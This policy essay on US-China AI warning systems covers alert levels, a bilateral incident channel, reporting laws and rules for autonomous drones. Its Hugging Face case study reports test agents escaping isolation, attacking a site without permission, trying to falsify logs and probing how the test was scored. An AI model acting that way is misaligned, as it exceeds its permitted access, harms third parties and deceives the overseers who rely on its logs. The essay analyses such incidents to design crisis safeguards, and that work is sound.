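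Adding indicators can make a warning system worse by producing more false alarms. If each of the six indicators in the table had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in a quiet quarter, at least one would give a false alarm in 47% of quiet quarters. Officials would do better to improve the indicators they have. Perfect detection would raise the probability of a real event after a single alert only from 14% to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%. In practice, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real events, so a government has to decide which error it considers worse.

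The 2% starting estimate is invented because nobody knows the true figure. Someone who started at 0.5% would reach only 4% after the first alert, while someone who started at 10% would reach 47%. Advisers who disagree sharply about an alert may therefore agree on the evidence and differ only in their starting estimates, so it would help if they wrote those down.

### What nuclear false alarms showed

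Nuclear warning systems have produced several false alarms of this kind. On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and traced the false warning to test data that had entered the live system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made warning displays show varying numbers of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed no missiles.

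On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five, distrusted the new system, and had no confirmation from ground radar. He reported the alert as a false alarm before he could be certain. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered it.

In all these cases people could compare the alarm with a separate sensor, or with a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. There is no equivalent of radar for detecting an AI breakthrough. An analyst who suspected one could check chip purchases, question defectors or ask to visit a declared site, and each might take weeks. Officials would usually have that long, so they should resist acting as fast as nuclear warning requires.

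A cyberattack or runaway agent may already be causing harm, so network sensors and a way to ask the other government what it knows are more important than a quarterly index.

### From an alert to a decision

In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of evidence that Japan would attack. The true signals were buried in noise (irrelevant or misleading reports) and became obvious only afterwards. An analyst watching Chinese AI faces the same problem. If a laboratory stops publishing, people will see that as a clear signal only if a breakthrough follows, and will otherwise forget it.

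Richard Betts, another American scholar of surprise, argued in 1978 that warning fails more often among the leaders who receive it than among the people who gather the intelligence. Leaders have fixed ideas, other crises to handle and good reasons to doubt an ambiguous report. If analysts warn more readily to compensate, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. Israel went on alert over Egyptian moves in the spring of 1973, but no attack came. In October it explained away similar signs until almost the last moment. An AI warning team with six false alerts for each true one could lose its audience in the same way.

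Small first responses offer some protection, because officials will forgive a false alert that takes a few days of staff time, and because such responses are less likely to frighten the rival. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that warnings often arrive before anyone understands them, and that leaders need less confidence to respond to a warning than to interpret it. A precaution can then provoke a reaction that seems to confirm the original warning.

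The commentary suggests asking four questions before acting: whether others will see the response, whether the government can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off options before officials understand what is happening. Asking a company for its logs easily passes this test, while moving bombers fails at least on visibility and perhaps on everything else. The argument is theoretical, and the commentary acknowledges that delay can sometimes be more dangerous, but taking private and reversible steps first is a sensible rule for designing alert levels.

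A possible scheme has four levels. The probabilities come from the example above and apply only if the indicators are independent.

| Level | Trigger | Probability in the example | Who hears | Prepared action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | All indicators within their usual range | Under 1% | Warning team | Collect evidence and report each quarter |
| Check | One indicator crosses its threshold | 14% | Heads of the intelligence agencies and AI institute | Repeat the test, question domestic companies, look for an innocent explanation |
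| Prepare | A second, independent indicator crosses its threshold | 57% | National security adviser, crisis team, closest allies | Ready backup sites, tighten laboratory security, ask the rival privately |
| Crisis | A third independent indicator confirms it, or serious harm has begun | 91%, or near certainty of harm | Head of government | Convene the crisis team, contact the rival's leaders, consider visible measures |

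Each alert level should lapse after a set time unless someone renews it, since an alert that nobody cancels gradually becomes normal. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "dashboard theater", in which a government displays indicators that do not lead to action. Making the action automatic would be the opposite mistake, so even at the highest level, the evidence should trigger a meeting, not a strike.

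Even a true alert could push leaders towards an attack, for the reasons that Rendall and colleagues give. The warning team should therefore estimate in the alert how long the rival would need to turn a better model into usable power.

### Who should run it

Intelligence agencies are the only bodies likely to discover a secret programme. They can combine intercepted messages with satellite pictures and human sources, and they already have access to the head of government. But outsiders cannot check their evidence, as the failure over Iraq's weapons showed in 2003. Their public warnings can also be so vague that it is hard to know what would prove them wrong. In April, for example, the Five Eyes, an alliance of American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months,"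 the alliance said (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026).

The agencies could use AI to sort the evidence, but they should not expect it to forecast a crisis. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Models have improved much since then, but two of the obstacles remain. There are few past cases to learn from, and individual leaders can act on impulse. The study found tracking known risk indicators more promising.

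Government AI institutes such as CAISI are better at testing models, can publish their methods, and can move quickly once a model is available. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. Three days may be enough for standard tests, but probably not for finding an ability that a model is concealing. The institutes also cannot test unreleased Chinese models.

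The International AI Safety Report, which the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, brings together experts from many countries, including China. Its second annual edition appeared in February 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members and a wider mandate. Both can establish what scientists agree on, which helps governments choose indicators and starting probabilities. Neither has access to secret intelligence, and an annual report is too infrequent to warn of an imminent crisis. The United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members, so it may not accept the panel's findings in a dispute.

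In *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen proposes a public "AI Doomsday Clock" with separate dials for autonomous, nuclear and cyber weapons. The clock could attract attention and put pressure on governments, but experts would move the hands by judgement, and the hands' positions would not be tied to a stated probability or a prepared response. Cohen concedes that decision-makers might be reluctant to rely on a public body without access to secrets.

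A small national warning team would work best inside the intelligence system. The AI institute would run the tests and have the right to record any disagreement in the same report. Outside scientists should review old alerts each year and count how many were false, because that count is needed to tell whether the 10% in the example was optimistic.

### Whether rivals could share an assessment

American and British testers already share evaluations, including one of Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart. Rivals would have to start with something less sensitive. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so Chinese and American institutes could run the same tests on Kimi K3 and an American open model, then compare results without revealing secrets. If CAISI found an eight-month gap and a Chinese institute found a two-month gap, they could at least look for the reason their results differed.

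The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments share risk indicators, evaluation results and patterns of incidents, using common definitions. Warning signs of AI systems escaping human control are the most promising subject, since a loss of control would harm both countries, while military uses are the least promising. Detailed evaluation results could show a rival which attacks a model is good at, so the institutes might exchange scores and methods but withhold the most dangerous test tasks.

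Politics could undermine even this. On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency publicly accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. In China, the editors who translated the CNAS study introduced it as the product of confrontational thinking, meant to build support for suppressing Chinese AI. A joint panel should leave the question of distillation to others, because it would probably collapse at its first meeting if it had to rule on it.

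Comparing results would reduce false alarms. If it cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 10% to 5%, the probability that an alert was correct would rise from 14% to 25%. Sharing results would not reveal a secret programme, so each government would still need its own intelligence to detect one.

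## Setting up a channel for AI incidents between governments

When an AI agent from one country is damaging systems in another, officials need an incident channel because they cannot wait for scientists to compare test results. China and the United States have agreed to create one, but by early December 2026 neither appears to have announced that it was working.

### How Washington and Beijing got this far

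The idea goes back to a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, which led to talks in Geneva the following May. The talks went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Keaten and Chan (2024) reported in *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* that the American delegation raised China's misuse of the technology. Interest revived in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments.

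US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the next talks in September, according to the Taiwanese news site udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue gets under way"). The White House published the results on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

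China's foreign ministry described the same two results but kept the term "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" (SI) instead. On 28 September a reporter asked the ministry whether China was changing its position, since the channel seemed closer to Washington's narrow approach than to Beijing's broad one. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("Chinese foreign ministry on the China-US AI dialogue mechanism") reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington. He did not discuss the channel itself.

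On 10 November Bessent said the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to share good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His word "serious" may matter, because the Chinese wording in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") covers "AI-related incidents" of any severity. Two days after the speech, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help control risks") supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by restricting technology exports.

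Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Trump announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. When NBC asked Trump in an interview what minimal safeguards would involve, he said that he and Xi had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* ("Trump reveals what he discussed with Xi Jinping in private").

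Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The summit does not seem to have settled either point. Caixin reported on 24 November that the next dialogue was still due that month, and udn gave the date as 27 November, but neither government appears to have published a result. Trump and Xi could return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

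The political opening may not last. Kyle Chan argues in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump is more willing to hold these discussions because he is confident in America's lead. McGuire said at the panel VOA covered that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. If both are right, a narrower gap could make an agreement harder to reach, which is a reason to settle the practical details now.

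### What earlier lines did well and badly

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In 1963, Washington and Moscow opened a direct link. It carried typed text because, in a spoken conversation, interpreters could make mistakes and leaders could say something rash. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. The Soviets might otherwise have taken them for an American intervention.

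A different kind of failure led to the 1986 convention on notifying nuclear accidents. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and Moscow announced the accident nearly three days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Under the convention, a state must notify others "forthwith" of an accident whose radiation could cross a border and affect their safety. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, add the suspected cause and other details as they become available, and keep a contact point open at all hours. But the convention sets no deadline in hours, and it lets the state where the accident happened judge whether the radiation is significant. Neighbours can at least measure radiation themselves, whereas the victim of an AI agent may detect the intrusion and still not know who was running the agent.

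In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which have mostly handled routine business such as notices of missile launches. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Because staff used the system constantly, they knew the message formats and would quickly notice a fault. In 2013 the two governments extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Three years later the Obama administration used the centres to warn Moscow about interference in the US election. The message got through, but Moscow's reply was noncommittal.

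American officials have had less success with China. After a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft on 1 April 2001, Chinese officials left the US embassy's calls unanswered for about 12 hours. The two armed forces agreed on a telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. His ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

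In 2001 Chinese officials probably had no instructions and no authority to speak without them. In 2023 Beijing refused to talk as a political response. Better equipment would not have fixed either problem. A standing rule that duty officers must acknowledge every message could prevent the first, but nothing can force a government to talk when it refuses for political reasons.

The hotlines that worked were staffed at all hours, had a fixed written format, were used regularly and served both sides. Beijing has sometimes treated American proposals for military hotlines as a way to make close surveillance of China safer for the Americans. An AI channel should be easier for Beijing to accept, because if an American AI agent got loose in a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would need the information more than Washington would.

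The AI dialogue is exposed to trade disputes in a way that the nuclear centres were not. According to udn, officials are preparing it within the framework for trade talks, where quarrels over chips are frequent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that, just before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip restrictions again and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The governments should therefore agree to keep the duty line open even if either of them suspends the dialogue.

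### What to report, and how quickly

Experts disagree on what should trigger a notice. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack clearly meets Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Triolo's trigger could produce an overwhelming number of notices. Under Chan's, some notices could come too late, since an intruder may be inside a hospital's network for days before anything fails.

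A better test is whether officials in the other country could reasonably mistake the incident for an attack. An agent that gained control of a pump at a Chinese waterworks would meet this test even if it never switched the pump off, but one that copied prices from a Chinese shopping site without permission would not. For borderline incidents, technical staff could exchange short notices without involving their superiors. Sisson, whom VOA also interviewed, said that communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

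Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has good reason to report its own accidents, but it will not announce an attack it ordered. It could still use the channel to warn that criminals on its territory were using AI to attack the other country, if the agreement covered such cases.

The deadline should apply to a first, incomplete notice. A limit of two hours from when the government learns of a qualifying incident would be demanding but possible, and updates could follow after 24 and 72 hours. If officials wait until they know the cause, the other side may decide whether to retaliate before hearing from them. The channel should carry questions as well as notices, because the victim will often be the first to see that something is wrong.

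A notice needs to give the recipient information it can act on: when the activity began, which internet addresses it came from, what the system appears to be doing, what its owner has done to stop it and how the victim can block it. It should mark each statement as confirmed, probable or unknown, and name someone who can answer technical questions.

Triolo suggested that dedicated technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. The natural American choices are CAISI, which already tests models, and the US cybersecurity agency, which deals with intrusions. China's national computer emergency response centre could do part of the same job. The Treasury can negotiate with He Lifeng, but it is poorly suited to taking urgent calls at night about a hostile program in a hospital. Whoever answers must be allowed to acknowledge the message, pass it on and answer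 basic factual questions without seeking permission.

Anyone can now fake an official's voice cheaply, and an AI agent loose in a network might block or alter ordinary email. Duty officers should therefore exchange written messages on equipment separate from the internet. The 1963 link is a useful precedent for securing these messages. Each government gave the other, through its embassy, tapes of random characters for encoding messages, and operators used each stretch of tape only once, so neither side had to reveal its better ciphers. This kind of code also stays secure even if people use AI to find weaknesses in other forms of encryption, which is an advantage after the announcements of December 2026.

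Even a genuine message could be misunderstood in translation. The US government now commonly uses the term "SI incident", but a translator might render it as an incident involving superintelligence. A Chinese official could then think that Washington had admitted to building a superintelligence. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' in talks with China during APEC") put the Chinese word for superintelligence in quotation marks, perhaps for this reason. Each side should write in its own language, as on the 1963 link, but the two should first agree on a glossary of a few dozen terms.

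Triolo thinks a channel could remain useful in tense periods, but how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Suppose an AI agent broke into a system through a previously unknown software flaw. A full description would help Chinese engineers repair their systems, but it would also help Chinese hackers attack unrepaired American ones. The notice could instead tell the engineers to disconnect a certain program until a repair is ready. It should leave out the model's design, and recipients should promise to use the information only for defence, although nobody could fully enforce that promise.

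### Making companies report first

Triolo's point that domestic reporting must come first is the most urgent practical advice on the subject, but American law does not yet follow it.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to tell an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Reports under these laws go to state officials, who would have to alert whoever runs the channel for the federal government. A 15-day deadline is also far too slow for a channel meant to prevent retaliation within hours.

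Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. But the rules mainly cover incidents that affect an operator's own network. If a Chinese company's agent escaped and damaged an American hospital while the company's own systems ran normally, it is less clear that the company would have to report it.

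A law written for the channel would require the developer or operator of an AI system to send its national government a short report within a few hours of reasonably suspecting that the system had caused harm outside the company's own network. This duty would apply wherever the victim was. Companies will hesitate to report a suspicion that regulators or plaintiffs might later use against them. The law could bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the early report as evidence of fault, while leaving the company liable for the accident and for concealing it.

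### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test because later investigations established much of what happened. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage. The last column assumes OpenAI would have shared what it knew with the US government the same day.

| Date | What happened | What Washington could have told Beijing |
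|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face | Nothing, because OpenAI had not traced the attack to its agents |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | That somebody had broken into a widely used American site |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | The likely source and the first steps to stop it |
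| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations published their investigations | How many agents took part, what they did and probably why |

Hugging Face is an American company, but Chinese developers publish many of their models on its site, so Beijing had a legitimate interest. On the evening of 20 July, an American duty officer could have sent this invented notice:

> **First notice, incomplete. 20 July 2026, 22:00 Washington time.** Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in a test run by the US company OpenAI probably broke into Hugging Face, a site where Chinese companies also publish AI models. The agents had no permission to do this. We have found no US government order for it. OpenAI is containing the agents, but we cannot yet confirm that all of them have stopped. We do not know whether they changed any files that belong to Chinese companies. Please ask your companies to compare their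 files on the site with their own copies before anyone uses the files on the site. If you saw unexplained activity on your networks after 10 July, please send us the times and the source addresses. You need not identify the affected systems. We will write again within 24 hours, even if we have nothing new.

The officer could not have said how many agents took part or what they were trying to do. METR answered both questions 37 days later, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. Because the agents had tried to falsify logs, an early reconstruction from those logs might have been wrong.

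The officer also could not have promised that the agents had gone nowhere else. If Washington had told Beijing in July that only Hugging Face was affected, the later news that an OpenAI agent had breached the Australian health portal would have made Chinese officials doubt the rest of the message, even if the two incidents proved to be unrelated. VOA attributes that news to the Australian government, while the Straits Times describes an acknowledgement by OpenAI, and neither mentions an official American warning. Washington and Beijing have far fewer other contacts for clearing up such a matter than close allies do.

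A question from the victim might have shortened the delay. If a Chinese platform had suffered the same attack, the Chinese government could have sent the US government the times and addresses on 16 July and asked whether any American lab was running agents that might explain them. The US government could then have asked a handful of companies. OpenAI might have found the answer that day instead of on 20 July, although falsified logs could still have misled it.

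Beijing would not have been obliged to believe the notice. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom the Straits Times quotes, thinks it unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much a notice might help. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion is deliberate. They expect Washington to report a real accident 80% of the time, but to send a false accident report as cover for a deliberate attack only 20% of the time. If a notice arrives, they should lower their estimate to about 10%:

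(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.10

If no notice arrives, the same reasoning raises Beijing's estimate that the incident was an attack to about 63%. Silence was weak evidence before the channel existed, but once both sides expect to use it, Beijing would treat silence as a sign of an attack, even if Washington is silent only because the company responsible has not reported the accident. A channel without domestic reporting could therefore make some incidents more dangerous. And if Beijing thought Washington was just as likely to send a notice to cover up a real attack, a notice would leave the estimate at 30%.

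### How the channel could fail

Officials can watch for most failures before a crisis, provided they record how long each message takes and compare early notices with later findings.

| Failure | Signs | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody answers test messages, or the duty officer has to seek permission | Daily tests, automatic acknowledgement and a second contact |
| Late notice | Journalists or victims regularly know first | Separate deadlines for companies and governments |
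| False reassurance | Each correction makes the incident larger | Mark every claim as confirmed, probable or unknown |
| Over-reporting | Most notices need no action and replies become slower | A technical level for minor incidents and a yearly review of the threshold |
| Intelligence gathering | Questions concern a model's design or a victim's defences, not how to stop the harm | Agreed questions and a right to decline others |

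False reassurance can be deliberate. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used the Moscow link to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited his troops, an explanation Carter publicly called false. An honest mistake can do similar damage, because the recipient may not be able to tell it from a lie. A government that doesn't know whether its agents have stopped should say so, even if that is embarrassing.

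Over-reporting may come from caution or from bad faith. A company that faces a heavy fine for missing a deadline will report almost anything, and a hostile government could bury one important admission among a hundred trivial notices. If 95 of every 100 messages need no action, staff will soon assume the next one doesn't either. The governments should therefore count how many notices led someone to act, for example by blocking an address or restoring a file.

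Each government will learn something about the other from the channel. If Washington asked which Chinese hospitals an agent had reached, the answer might help doctors and engineers, but it would also show where Chinese networks were weak. The notice above avoids this because it requests only times and source addresses. Even those could reveal how well China monitors its networks, so Beijing might send a few examples and withhold the rest.

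## Agreeing rules before a crisis

An incident channel lets officials ask what a foreign drone or AI agent is doing. They can judge the answer more easily if both governments have already agreed what such systems may do. Suppose Chinese and American drones must stay at least 500 metres from crewed ships, and a Chinese drone comes within 100 metres of a US destroyer. The captain knows at once that this is abnormal. The president can respond without shooting, by complaining that the drone broke a specific rule. Beijing can admit the breach without discussing who owns the surrounding sea.

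But the rule also makes a drone that breaks it look more threatening, because the captain may think Beijing broke the rule on purpose.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. In May 1967 the US destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past the American carrier *Essex*. Washington proposed talks in 1968, Moscow accepted in 1970, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Among other things, it required their forces to:

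- follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, and stay well clear of the other side's ships and formations
- avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships
- take great care when flying near the other side's ships and aircraft
- use agreed signals to show what they were about to do
- warn mariners, normally three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft

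The agreement set no minimum distance, although Moscow had wanted one, and it did not cover submerged submarines.

Both navies had reasons to comply. Each had ships that the other could ram, and neither had to give up a vessel or a stretch of ocean. Captains could see and photograph a breach. Once a year, officers from both navies met to go through the complaints, and they could speak frankly because no journalists or politicians were present. These meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when many other contacts stopped.

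Dangerous encounters became less common but did not end. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, large American and Soviet fleets crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious collision, even though Soviet ships rehearsed attacks on American carriers. But in 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The agreement worked best against recklessness by individual captains, and it could not stop a government that had decided on a confrontation. Relations were also improving in the early 1970s for other reasons, so the agreement was not the only reason dangerous encounters became less common.

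In 1998 and 2014, China and the United States signed accords similar to the US-Soviet one, but incidents between their ships and aircraft continued. This is probably because China objects to American surveillance near its coast regardless of how the crews behave, whereas the Soviet navy wanted the same freedom to sail the oceans as the American navy.

### Rules for drones that make their own decisions

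Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They were concerned that machines follow their programming even when the situation has changed, whereas a person can follow an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war". The agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around foreign forces. Governments would share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult each other when something went wrong. The agreement would have to be in writing but need not be legally binding.

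The proposal's main strength is that it regulates behavior that others can observe. Outsiders cannot inspect a drone's software, but they can see whether it keeps its distance. Horowitz and Scharre also want rules that no one could break without hurting themselves. For example, soldiers who refuse to take prisoners give the enemy a reason to fight to the death.

One such rule is a "shoot-second posture", under which an autonomous system fires only if somebody fires at it. If every country adopted the rule, in theory no drone would start a battle, but a drone that mistook a flare for a missile could still fire first. A safer rule for peacetime would be to retreat without firing, since losing a drone kills nobody. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate.

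Two other ideas are harder to put into practice. Militaries could mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, but observers would have to trust and understand the marking, and even operators have misunderstood what their own systems would do. Governments could also close some areas to autonomous systems. But the most dangerous areas are those that several countries claim, and withdrawing drones from them might look like giving up the claim.

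Horowitz and Scharre point to submarines as a warning. Before the First World War, the laws of naval warfare expected a warship to stop a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this could easily be sunk, so the rules collapsed. Rules for drones could fail in the same way if obeying them meant losing battles, which is a good reason to limit such rules to peacetime and the early stages of a crisis. War on the Rocks reports that in scenario exercises, such confidence-building measures seemed unlikely to work once a full-blown crisis had begun.

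The idea has some support in China. Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, argued in 2020 for confidence-building measures covering military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. But few people have worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. After a workshop partly funded by the grant, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all previous years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests building on existing maritime talks between China and the United States.

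### What the two governments have said about human control

The clearest commitment so far concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that Beijing distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and that agreeing would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. This is one participant's account, but the Chinese government's summary of the meeting repeated the commitment.

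The evidence for the newer commitment, on military decisions generally, is weaker. It comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi's general point about ensuring that "AI always remains under human control", as translated in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

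| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | The same two results; Xi also said that people must keep control of AI |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must be involved in military decisions, and AI must not take major military action by itself | Xi said that AI must stay under human control; nothing on military decisions |

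Official summaries leave out a great deal, so Xinhua's silence does not show that Bessent was wrong. But an American diplomat who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen commitment would have no published Chinese text to quote. Xinhua reported that the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for "constructive strategic stability". They could write the commitment into that plan.

Bessent described the agreement in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require human involvement even when a drone chooses where to fly, while the second would allow AI to start a small operation alone. Udinmwen (2026), in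 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained what "major" means or how anyone would monitor compliance.

"Involved" is just as vague. An officer could approve the launch of a drone swarm at nine in the morning and leave it to choose 300 targets by noon. Another might approve every target separately but have only 20 seconds for each. Both officers are involved, but neither makes much of a decision. In his reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao warns that the human role in many systems shrinks to formal approval, and argues that governments should be able to show that the control is real.

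The 2024 sentence also leaves a gap because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could make that decision personally, in a few minutes, on the basis of a false warning from an AI system. In 2022 the Pentagon went further, promising to keep a person involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. If China and the United States added "informing" to their commitment, it would also cover early warning.

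In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl suggests a narrower rule that a person must authorise any use of a weapon in peacetime encounters, such as when a fighter intercepts a foreign aircraft. "Authorise" is far clearer than "involved". But a foreign navy that sees a drone fire can't tell whether anyone authorised it, so the rule would work better alongside limits on visible behaviour.

### Three rules that nobody has agreed

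*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives two conditions for judging which further rules might succeed. States have to want a limit on a weapon, which depends on how they weigh its military value against its horrors and dangers. The limit must also be feasible, meaning that it is clear, that states can comply with it and check each other's compliance, and that it doesn't need too many countries to take part.

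**No attacks on nuclear command systems.** Kahl proposes that China and the United States promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command and communications. A leader who loses contact with the nuclear forces may assume that an attack has begun, so both countries would be safer if neither tried to cut that contact. Only two governments would have to agree at first, and the promise would not require either to give up any warheads. By contrast, Trump said in November that a joint limit on nuclear weapons would be very hard to negotiate, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01.

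The main difficulty is that many satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Generals on both sides would object to a rule that protected them all, because it would bar them from disrupting an ordinary invasion, but a rule limited to systems with only a nuclear role might protect very little. Spies also need to enter a network to read its traffic, and the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage. Kahl's wording would not cover a human hacker who did the same damage without AI.

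A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a more modest starting point. Each promised to notify the other immediately of signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. A Chinese-American version could add a promise not to disable, by any means, the links through which leaders control nuclear weapons. A government that found foreign code in those links would then have a reason to ask about it before assuming the worst, although the agreement would not stop a determined attacker.

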